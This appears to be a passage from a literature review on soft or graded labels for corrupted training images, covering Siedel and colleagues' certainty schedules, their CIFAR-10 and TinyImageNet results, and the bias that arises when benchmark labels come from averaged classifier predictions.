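Siedel and colleagues made the labels of training images less certain as the images were changed more strongly. They set the level of certainty using published human experiments, another model's accuracy or a simple formula, and these sources gave very different levels for the same rotation. They also tried several image-similarity scores, but left them out of the training experiments because none behaved sensibly for every kind of change. Whichever source they used, a given strength of change lowered the certainty of every label equally, although the same crop may remove the whole object from one photograph and nothing important from another.

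Training with graded labels helped for some single kinds of change, such as covered patches, but the benefit disappeared when training combined many kinds. The heaviest grading lowered accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 87.1% to 85.4%, and on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, from 31.0% to 26.4%. These experiments show that assigning too little certainty can do harm, but not how graded labels would work in scoring. A scoring system would also have to choose where its certainty levels come from.

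*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* gives each corrupted image a graded label by averaging the probabilities from four classifiers. On CIFAR-10, these labels were closer to human labels than those in an earlier artificial dataset. But the human labels came from people who saw the clean images, so the comparison can't show whether the graded labels match what people see in the corrupted images. The closest matches came from mild weather and digital effects, as one would expect if those effects barely changed the images.

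When models make the labels, a tested model can also gain points by sharing their mistakes. The four classifiers often labelled CIFAR-10 pictures "frog" under severe noise and "cat" under blur. These errors suit the benchmark's purpose, which is to study how models learn from faulty labels, but they would distort a robustness score. If the classifiers gave a noisy picture of a bird 0.7 for "frog" and 0.1 for "bird", a tested model that answered "frog" would earn 0.7 points, while one that correctly answered "bird" would earn 0.1.
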